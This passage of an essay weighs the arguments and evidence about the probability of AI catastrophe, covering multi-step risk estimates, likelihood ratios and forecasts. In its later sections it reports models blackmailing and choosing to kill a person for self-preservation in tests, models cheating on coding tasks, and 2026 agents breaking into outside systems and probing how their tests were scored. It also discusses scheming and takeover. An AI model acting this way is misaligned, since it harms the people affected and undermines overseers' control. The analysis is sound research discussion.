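A smaller example shows where the low results come from. Suppose that catastrophe needs three steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying averages gives 12.5%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

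| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |

Half of the combinations have a risk below 1%. One low factor is enough to make a product low, because the other factors are probabilities and can't exceed 1. Yet the mean of the eight results is still exactly 12.5%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. Using distributions therefore changes the typical result but not the average.

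In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter named Ross, who worked at the FTX Foundation, argued that decisions should rely on the ordinary mean rather than the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and you have no idea which. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance is 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should accept. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to refuse a good bet.

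Ross is right about this, because expected value depends on the mean. By his account, the mean in the forum version of the essay was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Multiplying the survey averages gave 18.7%. If both figures came from the same answers and method, they should have matched, so the two calculations must have differed in some way. Another commenter defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining the opinions of equally well-informed forecasters. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred it and that his real subject was the distribution.

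The distribution matters if someone can find out which kind of world we live in. Bates wanted funders to spend more on that question, particularly on whether people could contain a misaligned machine. But Ross noted that the same 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of near-certain disaster and a 90% chance of near-safety. The choice between these descriptions matters in practice only if it affects what somebody can learn or change.

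The random draws also combine one respondent's answer to one step with another's answer to the next, which removes any correlation between the steps. In the three-step example, if the three probabilities were always all 10% or all 90%, the mean would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Bates's method therefore has the weakness that Soares found in Carlsmith's. Bates did not claim that the danger was negligible. He wrote that he would think very hard before accepting a 1.6% chance of death to donate bone marrow to a stranger, and he expected most worthwhile work on AI risk to remain worthwhile.

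### Treating survival as the unlikely outcome

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In reply to people who told him that his scenario of doom seemed to require many specific events, he argued that survival does, and listed what has to go right. There must be some way of using early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer must be years ahead of its rivals, or the rivals must all be unusually cautious. Researchers must see every lethal problem in time, and do much of the work before they have a real AGI to study. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology.

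A reader who multiplies these together could commit the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, as Soares himself noted. He agreed that the items are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He said the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many more items he listed. His 90% therefore rests mainly on a single judgment about competence rather than on the length of the list.

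He supported that judgment by citing COVID-19, which he thought had given governments a warning about pandemics that they wasted. In the earlier exchange, Carlsmith found part of this comparison fairly compelling but also pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that drew strong reactions against nuclear power. He thought that an AI that killed 50 million people and was then stopped would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect one because he thought few systems would be able to do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone.

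Some of the conditions Soares sets for survival are also unnecessary. In a sample argument he offered Carlsmith, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance that all three hold is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without one of them. If we suppose that survival is certain when all three hold and has a 20% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival rises to 38%.

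Human defences are disjunctive too, in that only one has to hold to stop a machine from taking over. Different attempts at takeover may also fail for the same reason. Carlsmith said that the frightening scenarios mostly involve nanotechnology or engineered diseases, and that scenarios are harder to construct without these or almost unlimited hacking ability. Soares thought that the main obstacle to building such weapons is thinking, and that a machine that understood proteins well enough could hire people over the internet to do the physical work. If he is wrong and the designs need years of laboratory trial and error, the same delay would block several of the most dangerous routes and give people longer to notice an attempt.

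Soares's colleagues at MIRI have also argued, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. But an AI that outperformed humans would not necessarily defeat them. A commenter called titotal complained that Soares's 2022 post treats the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is weak. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself, and called this a strong hint but not a proof. The hint is limited because Go has fixed rules and a program can easily play millions of games, whereas nobody can rehearse a takeover of the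 world that way.

Long lists of routes to disaster can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that small overestimates build up when someone adds the probabilities of alternatives. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance and an advocate estimates each at 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of 10%.

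### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build the reversal into the structure of their estimate. They start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity is to survive, one of these premises must be false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways that could happen:

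- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us;
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the article, explains that the decision-maker here assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could save it, whereas most people look for what could end humanity on the assumption that it will otherwise continue.

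The arithmetic is less of a reversal than it looks, because catastrophe still requires several things to happen together, in this case the failure of four defences. Cappelen and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each defence is a slice with holes and disaster happens only when the holes line up. Someone who gives each defence a 50% chance of saving humanity, if the earlier ones fail, gets a 6% chance of doom (0.5⁴), close to Carlsmith's first figure. If each defence has only a 20% chance, doom rises to 41% (0.8⁴). The new starting point may make readers more sceptical about each defence, but a reader who answers "about 50%" every time will still get a low number.

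Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the probability of doom is higher than this sort of calculation at first suggests, even for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, because of how the layers relate to each other. Defences might fail together, and two that each fail half the time, but always together, are no better than one. For example, if researchers can't give machines safe goals because they don't understand how machines form goals, they will probably also struggle to detect dangerous goals.

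The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, but Cappelen and colleagues, replying to their critics, say that they are considering possible failures over thousands of years. A defence with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at some point in a thousand years. Their probability of doom is therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

### A ten-step forecast after three years

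Most of these estimates concern events that may be decades away, but a 2023 forecast of AI progress can already be compared with some evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed on a large scale.

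| Step by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Open, with AI progress ahead of most recent forecasts |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | Open |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker | 16% | Open until there is an AGI to price |
| Cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% | Open |
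| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | Open, since the amount needed depends on the AGI |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | No derailment so far |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | No derailment so far |

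The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying so many is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answered the two usual objections by saying that they had kept the steps general enough to cover many possible routes and had used conditional probabilities throughout. Some of these are lower than the unconditional ones. For example, they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely, because a country whose rival has AGI might fear for its economy and its army. Conditioning on earlier steps can lower later probabilities as well as raise them, so the multiple-stage fallacy is not a reason to raise every estimate.

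The lack of a derailment since 2023 is weak evidence against the forecast. Even if the risk of derailment were spread evenly up to 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the forecast's total only from 0.4% to just under 0.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risk to grow as AGI came closer, which would make the increase smaller.

Software progress alone would not overturn the estimate either. If we treat the first two steps as certain, the total is still only 1.7%. If we also treat the third as certain, it rises to about 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that an AGI would probably need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain. They thought that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware would improve by at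 most about 100 times in 15 years. An AGI that needed as much computing as a brain would then still cost about 1,000 times too much to run, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

A low probability of transformative AGI also doesn't imply a low probability of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which a machine designs a weapon that kills everyone, because a machine would need to do that only once, so its hourly cost would hardly matter. The danger that worried Soares could therefore be more likely than their 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI.

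### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared many AI forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

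Forecasts for 2025 alone had been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results on several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was the only one where the median fell short by as much as 20 percentage points. Forecasters can evidently predict a year of progress fairly well but still greatly underestimate progress when it speeds up.

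These results count against sceptics' habit of treating slow progress as the cautious assumption. They bear most directly on Carlsmith's first premise. If that premise were certain and nothing else changed, his original estimate of 5% would rise to 7.9%. Tests of mathematics and computer use provide much less evidence about whether unsafe systems will look attractive to deploy, or whether people will correct them in time.

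The speed of progress may still affect those later premises. Soares said most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. If he is right, an early arrival makes the first premise true and leaves less time to solve the problems in the third and fifth, so those premises should become more probable too. Carlsmith thought developers would learn to make AI safer by working with gradually more capable systems. On his view, faster progress is less worrying if each step still leaves time to find and fix mistakes.

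## Evidence for events that have never happened

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to check it. Kruel's second main objection in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* was that the steps towards catastrophe have little evidence behind them, however one multiplies their probabilities. gwern replied that nobody can observe such a scenario before it happens. The same was once true of every disaster that did happen, so the lack of a past case doesn't show that the danger is unreal. But without a past case, all the evidence is indirect, and people disagree about how much weight to give it.

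### How far evidence should move a belief

The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Weak evidence has a ratio close to 1 because it is about as likely to appear whether or not the hypothesis is true.

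The ratio works on odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability (a "prior") that a certain kind of AI will turn on its makers, then learns of an experimental result that is five times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 4.8%. The same calculation can be done by counting 10,000 imaginary worlds, in 100 of which the AI turns on its makers. If the experiment gives this result in half of those 100 worlds and a tenth of the other 9,900, it does so in 50 + 990 = 1,040 worlds. The AI turns on its makers in 50 of those 1,040, or about 4.8%.

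The same experiment would raise an initial estimate of 50% to 83%. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the danger. Weak evidence can add up. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise an estimate of 1% to 56%. But a hundred people repeating the same argument provide little more evidence than one person making it.

Failing to find something lowers its probability only if the search had a good chance of finding it. Before the telescope, nobody could have seen moons around other planets even if they were there. The lack of sightings was equally likely either way, a likelihood ratio of 1, so it was no reason to think that the planets had no moons. Anyone who calls AI catastrophe unlikely for lack of evidence therefore needs to show either that the evidence would have appeared by now or that the prior was low.

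### Low probabilities and unsupported ones

The chance that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is low, about 0.1%, but very well supported. Many probabilities given in debates about extinction are higher and have much less evidence behind them. In the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, someone asked why an estimate was 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%. The answer was that it was a subjective judgement and 0.5% would be too low. The 5% may be a good guess, but a sceptic cannot check it.

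Some philosophers think that nobody should assign a single probability in such cases. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* gives Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and many philosophers would answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but the symmetry between odd and even makes 50% a natural answer there. AI catastrophe has no such symmetry, so estimating its probability is more like estimating what will come out of the bag next.

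A range of probabilities honestly describes ignorance, but it can lead to poor decisions. Suppose someone is offered two bets on whether the next object is toothpaste. The first wins $15 if it is and loses $10 if it isn't, and the second wins $15 if it isn't and loses $10 if it is. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Anyone with a single probability for toothpaste will want at least one of the bets, because the first is worth taking above 40% and the second below 60%. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% can justify turning down each bet, and so miss the guaranteed $5.

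The amount of evidence behind an estimate also affects how much the next observation should change it. Suppose you know that a bag holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The chance of drawing red is 10%, and if you draw a red ball and put it back, the chance is still 10%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the balls are red and a 90% chance that all are white. The chance of red on the first draw is again 10%, but after one red ball it is 100%. Someone whose estimate of AI risk rests on little evidence should expect good evidence to change it a lot, up or down.

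### From arguments to incidents

The table below ranks the main kinds of evidence about AI catastrophe by how much they reveal about real machines, starting with the weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Power is useful for almost any goal | Whether very capable AI would seek power, and how far it would go |
| Analogy | Evolution produced people with desires nobody could have predicted | Whether training gives AI the goals its makers intend |
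| Laboratory demonstration | AI models choose to kill a person in an invented scenario | Whether current training leaves dangerous tendencies |
| Real incident | A public chatbot makes antisemitic remarks | Whether such tendencies get past testing and do harm |

The ranking almost reverses if we judge each kind of evidence by how close it comes to the catastrophe. Incidents show what systems too weak to take over the world have done in it, while theoretical arguments can cover far stronger systems that nobody yet has to test them on. In Carlsmith's terms, the best evidence bears on whether safe systems are hard to build and whether unsafe ones get deployed. Hardly any evidence bears directly on whether the unsafe systems' power-seeking would grow until humanity permanently lost control.

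Researchers have less evidence about AI risk than about risks such as climate change. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that climate researchers have reasonably valid models, records of the effects of earlier temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. Researchers on AI risk have abstract arguments that use vague words such as "intelligence" and "objectives", rough analogies, and observations of present systems that may be very unlike future ones. The evolution of human intelligence is a single data point, and it differs from the development of AI in important ways.

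Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the example of human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the comparison fails. Natural selection can act only on genes, which hold very little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

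This is a good objection to the evolutionary analogy, but it replaces one analogy with another. Children are also born with a human brain, which an AI lacks. Since the two analogies support opposite conclusions and nobody knows which resemblance matters more, neither should have a likelihood ratio far from 1.

The laboratory demonstrations and incidents involve actual AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list six pieces of evidence that AI has "alien drives". These include a Claude model that used blackmail in a test, models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic made up, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and they stress that it is rare.

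Whether the list is good evidence depends on the question. Blackmail is no more likely from a machine with alien drives than from one with human drives, so it doesn't support the book's theory. But it is much more likely if current training often fails to produce well-behaved machines than if it reliably succeeds. One commenter on the essay noted that a danger from powerful machines with human vices would be a different argument and need its own assessment. That is correct, but anyone judging the whole class of AI catastrophes has to include that danger.

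### What critics want to see

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work, so they have a stake in the answer. They mainly object that the book relies on stories instead of research findings. By their count, the chapter meant to establish the central claim contains about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, with almost no research on real AI.

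They concede, as gwern would want, that asking for a hostile superhuman machine as proof would be unreasonable. But they want separate evidence for the theory behind the prediction, and a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems can't get any. This is a fair standard. If a theory makes bad behaviour more likely than its rivals do, it must make good behaviour less likely, so the two can't both be evidence for it. Its supporters should therefore say in advance which one would be.

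Barnett and colleagues go further and treat good behaviour as strong evidence of safety. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison people, they write, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The example works because we know that very few colleagues poison anyone, so the prior is tiny before the cookies appear. We have no such record for a new kind of machine. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a related point through a story about Bernie Bankman, who has so far been giving people money. Some characters conclude from observation that he is honest. Another replies that "honest" and "scheming" are both theories about something nobody has observed, and that the payments alone can't show which is true. If an honest man and a swindler would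 both have paid by now, the payments have a likelihood ratio of 1.

But few scheming AIs would hide their scheming perfectly. Suppose a scheming AI had a 20% chance of revealing itself each year and an honest one would never appear to be scheming. Three years without signs of scheming would then be 0.8³, or about 0.51, times as likely with a scheming AI as with an honest one, which would lower a 50% probability of scheming to 34%. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence of safety. The evidence is stronger the harder people look and the worse the AI is at hiding, and weaker if the AI can detect when people are watching.

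Barnett and colleagues also argue that people will be able to correct mistakes as AI gradually becomes stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must make AI safe before it can kill everyone, and that their methods must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these stages. They expect AI to spend time in a middle ground, like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect people to be able to see and fix problems during this period. They also note that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But all of those models were too weak to resist correction, so their record is better evidence about the early part of this period than about the late part.

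*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum essay from January 2026, asks for stronger evidence, of the kind used in evidence-based policy, meaning studies that have survived wide scrutiny and replication. Two popular forms of argument fail this standard. Narratives such as *AI 2027*, a forecast told largely as a story, can always be given a different ending, and home-made predictive models can support almost any conclusion. The essay compares such models to budget forecasts for a new railway, which politicians make optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they support the project.

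The essay's most useful complaint is that people use evidence for one thing as evidence for another. It cites a well-known test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measures how long a task AI can complete. The tasks come mostly from programming, where a computer can check the answers, so success might not carry over to other work. Scores on very hard mathematics have risen since then, which shows that progress did spread beyond programming. But computers can check much of mathematics too, so the doubt remains for work that is harder to check. This doubt also concerns capabilities, and a person could accept every forecast of AI progress and still want separate evidence that AI will be dangerous.

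According to the essay, existential risk from AI is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. This is true if the goal is to believe the claim, since raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. But a ratio of 100 would still raise it to about 1%, which could justify some action if the disaster were large enough.

A commenter argued along these lines that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and may have no better evidence behind it. The essay's author replied that the real alternative is to spend the money on causes with proven benefits. That is a reasonable way for a donor to see the choice, but as the commenter pointed out, strong evidence that one cause does good is not strong evidence that it does more good than another. On this view, weak evidence is a reason to lower an estimate rather than treat it as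 zero.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

Thorstad and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell have argued over how much support a small probability needs. Thorstad (2022) showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

In a simplified example, humanity has a 20% chance of dying out every century, so it survives four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk raises the average to five, because the risk in later centuries remains. But if the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, humanity survives about 800,000 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk adds 200,000. The claim that risk is high now but will soon be very low is called the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad concluded that it is probably false.

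Chappell answered that a hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is probably false. In the example, if the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries on average. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

In a December 2025 post on Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objected to what he called the "nontrivial probability gambit", which assigns a respectable probability to an implausible claim without offering new evidence for it. He argues that anyone can invent claims with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below 10^−100. He would respond to such a claim by arguing that it is implausible, rather than by inventing an equally vast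 future of Christmas cheer to cancel it out.

Thorstad adds that most detailed claims about the distant future must be very improbable, because most of them exclude one another. The strong form of the time of perils hypothesis requires that risk is now 10% to 20% per century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to put the hypothesis's probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. Multiplied by 10^−15, the 200,000 centuries in the example come to almost nothing.

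He also warns that repeating the move makes an argument much less probable. If an argument needs five doubtful assumptions, and each has a 1% probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all five hold is 10^−10. Even very large stakes may not make up for a probability that small.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. The 1% was an illustration for people who already found the hypothesis credible, and his point was about how expected value works. In a 2022 paper, Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. Chappell allows that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they think it deserves one, as he does with Pascal's mugging. But he doesn't think that the carols are remotely as credible as the time of perils, or that Thorstad's priors should be accepted by default.

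Chappell is right that calling a claim "probably false" does not defeat an argument from expected value. Thorstad is right that somebody who relies on a probability of 1% should be able to say why it isn't 10^−15. They still disagree about priors, and the carols example does little to settle that. It is a single silly story, whereas risk could fall to a low level in many ways. Also, nobody is trying to make carols compulsory, but people want to avoid extinction and will try to lower the risk.

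Thorstad makes the same complaint about the claim that AI poses a large existential risk in the near future. This claim is easier to support, because there are arguments, experiments and incidents to discuss, even if their likelihood ratios are modest. This evidence doesn't settle whether the probability is 1% or 20%, but it makes a probability as low as 10^−15 hard to defend.

Chappell also thinks that rough estimates are better than none, and that refusing to give a number usually amounts to treating something as worth zero. Someone who confidently prefers a proven health charity to AI safety work has already made a judgement about what the AI work is worth, and an explicit number makes that judgement easier to criticise.

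Critics replied that a number can be as arbitrary as a feeling. One suggested suspending judgement about the distant effects of our actions and choosing for other reasons, such as moral principles that don't depend on those effects. That position is coherent, and it differs from tacitly assuming that the risk is zero. But someone who ignores AI risk because other causes do more good can't take it, because their reason relies on a comparison of effects. Chappell accepted that it can be reasonable to discount a weakly supported estimate.

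### Why obscure dangers stay worrying

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* argues that the dangers that worry people most will tend to be the ones they understand least, because an initial worry tends to survive when evidence is hard to get. Suppose that a sensible person, on first hearing about a plausible danger, gives a 10% probability to its being a major threat to humanity. There is then about a 90% chance that a clear understanding of the danger would be reassuring. People usually get that reassurance when a danger is easy to study, but when it is hard to study, their estimate stays at 10%.

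The essay gives a model with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying and a 90% chance of never paying, and players can't see what they have won. The first machine has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer to find out which type it is. The second has no markings. Most likely, the player learns that the first machine never pays and still thinks the second has a 10% chance of always paying. It then makes sense to play the second machine, although it was no more promising at the start.

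One reader took this to mean that human psychology makes people overestimate risks. The author denied this and said the argument was about how a rational person should think. The arithmetic supports this. If the player could investigate the second machine, there would be a 10% chance of becoming certain that it pays and a 90% chance of becoming certain that it doesn't. The player's estimate after investigating would therefore average 10%, the same as before. The player should expect to be reassured but shouldn't relax in advance, because the less likely result would be much worse. Later generations may well think people who feared AI were too anxious, but the fear could still have been reasonable at the time.

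But the argument depends on the starting figure, which other readers disputed. One said that far more than 90% of the ideas that make people think "maybe that could be a huge threat" turn out to be nothing much. If 99% of them end up at a 1% risk and the other 1% at certainty, the starting figure should be about 2%. The author answered that 10% was for a handful of the most plausible dangers, such as overpopulation, which seemed plausible to many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the figure for something like the collapse of honeybee populations would start below 1%. Another reader thought that a technology more powerful than humans might deserve a starting figure of 50%.

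Persistent worry can preserve a bias, though it is not one in itself. If people initially put the probability of every danger at 10% when 2% would be right, research will eventually correct the estimate for climate change, but the estimate for AI will stay five times too high because no evidence arrives to lower it. Likewise, nothing will raise the estimate of a sceptic who starts too low, at one in a million. Because starting estimates persist in this way, it is also unfair to ask, as some people who fear AI do, how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. The question assumes that the probability starts high and that others must lower it.

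### Warnings that don't come true

People have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and none has happened. How much this counts against them depends on the probabilities they gave. If someone gave each of five new models a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, they were badly wrong, because the chance of avoiding one across all five would have been 1 in 100,000. If they gave each model a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding one would have been 77%, so the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against their forecast.

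Evidence works differently for a warning that AI will become dangerous at some unknown level of ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will be fatal, and that if so, each is equally likely to be the fatal one. Every safe generation is evidence that none will be fatal, but it also leaves fewer generations that could be the fatal one.

| Safe generations so far | Chance that a fatal one is still to come | Chance that it is the next one |
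|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

With each safe generation, people in this position should become more doubtful that the disaster will ever come, but also more careful about the next generation. Each side of the AI debate tends to notice only half of this. Critics who count the failed warnings may miss that the next step can be riskier than the last. People who keep warning that the danger is just ahead should admit that the case for it has weakened, unless other evidence has made up the difference. Ten safe generations would refute this particular theory, and a supporter who then moves the limit to twenty should explain why it wasn't twenty before.

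### What happened in 2026

In 2026, companies and evaluators disclosed incidents that supply some of the missing evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they weren't. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

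These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents will overstep limits while pursuing a task, because such break-ins are much more likely if agents tend to do this than if they reliably stay within bounds. They also weaken the objection that fears about AI rest only on stories, since the agents' actions affected real companies. And they are a reason not to rely on defences that assume each agent works alone.

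These incidents are much weaker evidence about whether humanity will lose control. Suppose, for illustration, that incidents like these were 90% likely to have happened by now if humanity will eventually lose control, and 60% likely if it won't, because developers of any new technology make mistakes and then correct them. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability of losing control to about 14%. Incidents in which agents hid their actions from investigators, or kept resisting after people tried to stop them, would be stronger evidence.

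## Why exact probabilistic reasoning is out of reach

Each calculation so far involved only a few conditions. But a person's beliefs about AI connect to thousands of others, about chip factories, governments, human motives and so on, and a change in one ought to change many of the rest. Kruel's third premise was that a limited reasoner cannot work out all these changes. Theorems in computer science support him, but they concern methods that must work for every possible set of beliefs, so we can infer little from them about any particular set.

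### Belief networks

Thirty true-or-false propositions, such as "someone builds AGI by 2040" or "a war disrupts the supply of chips", can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Someone who makes no simplifying assumptions needs a probability for every combination, and has to add up half of those probabilities to find the probability of a single proposition.

A belief network (also called a Bayesian network) can greatly reduce the number of probabilities that must be specified. It is a diagram in which an arrow runs from A to B if the probability of B depends directly on A. Each proposition has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the propositions with arrows pointing to it. Suppose the 30 propositions form a chain, so that each depends only on the one before. The first needs one number. The other 29 need two each, one for when the previous proposition is true and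 one for when it is false, so the whole network needs 59 numbers instead of 1.07 billion.

Chains are also easy to calculate with. If A is 65% likely, and B is 80% likely when A is true and 10% likely when A is false, then the probability of B is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 55.5%. Repeating this calculation 28 more times gives the probability of the last proposition. Carlsmith's scenario requires all six of his premises, so he only had to multiply.

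The calculation gets harder when arrows branch and rejoin. A war might affect both the supply of chips and governments' willingness to regulate, and both of these might affect whether a developer cuts corners on safety. Chips and regulation are then no longer independent, so the calculation has to track their combinations. With enough such connections, the number of combinations can approach the billion again, even if the tables themselves stay small.

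### Easy to check, hard to solve

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. The table compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Size of the problem (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
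|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00003 seconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.0007 seconds | 39 billion years |

Faster computers hardly help with the last column. One a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more propositions in the same time.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group requires looking at only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

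A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

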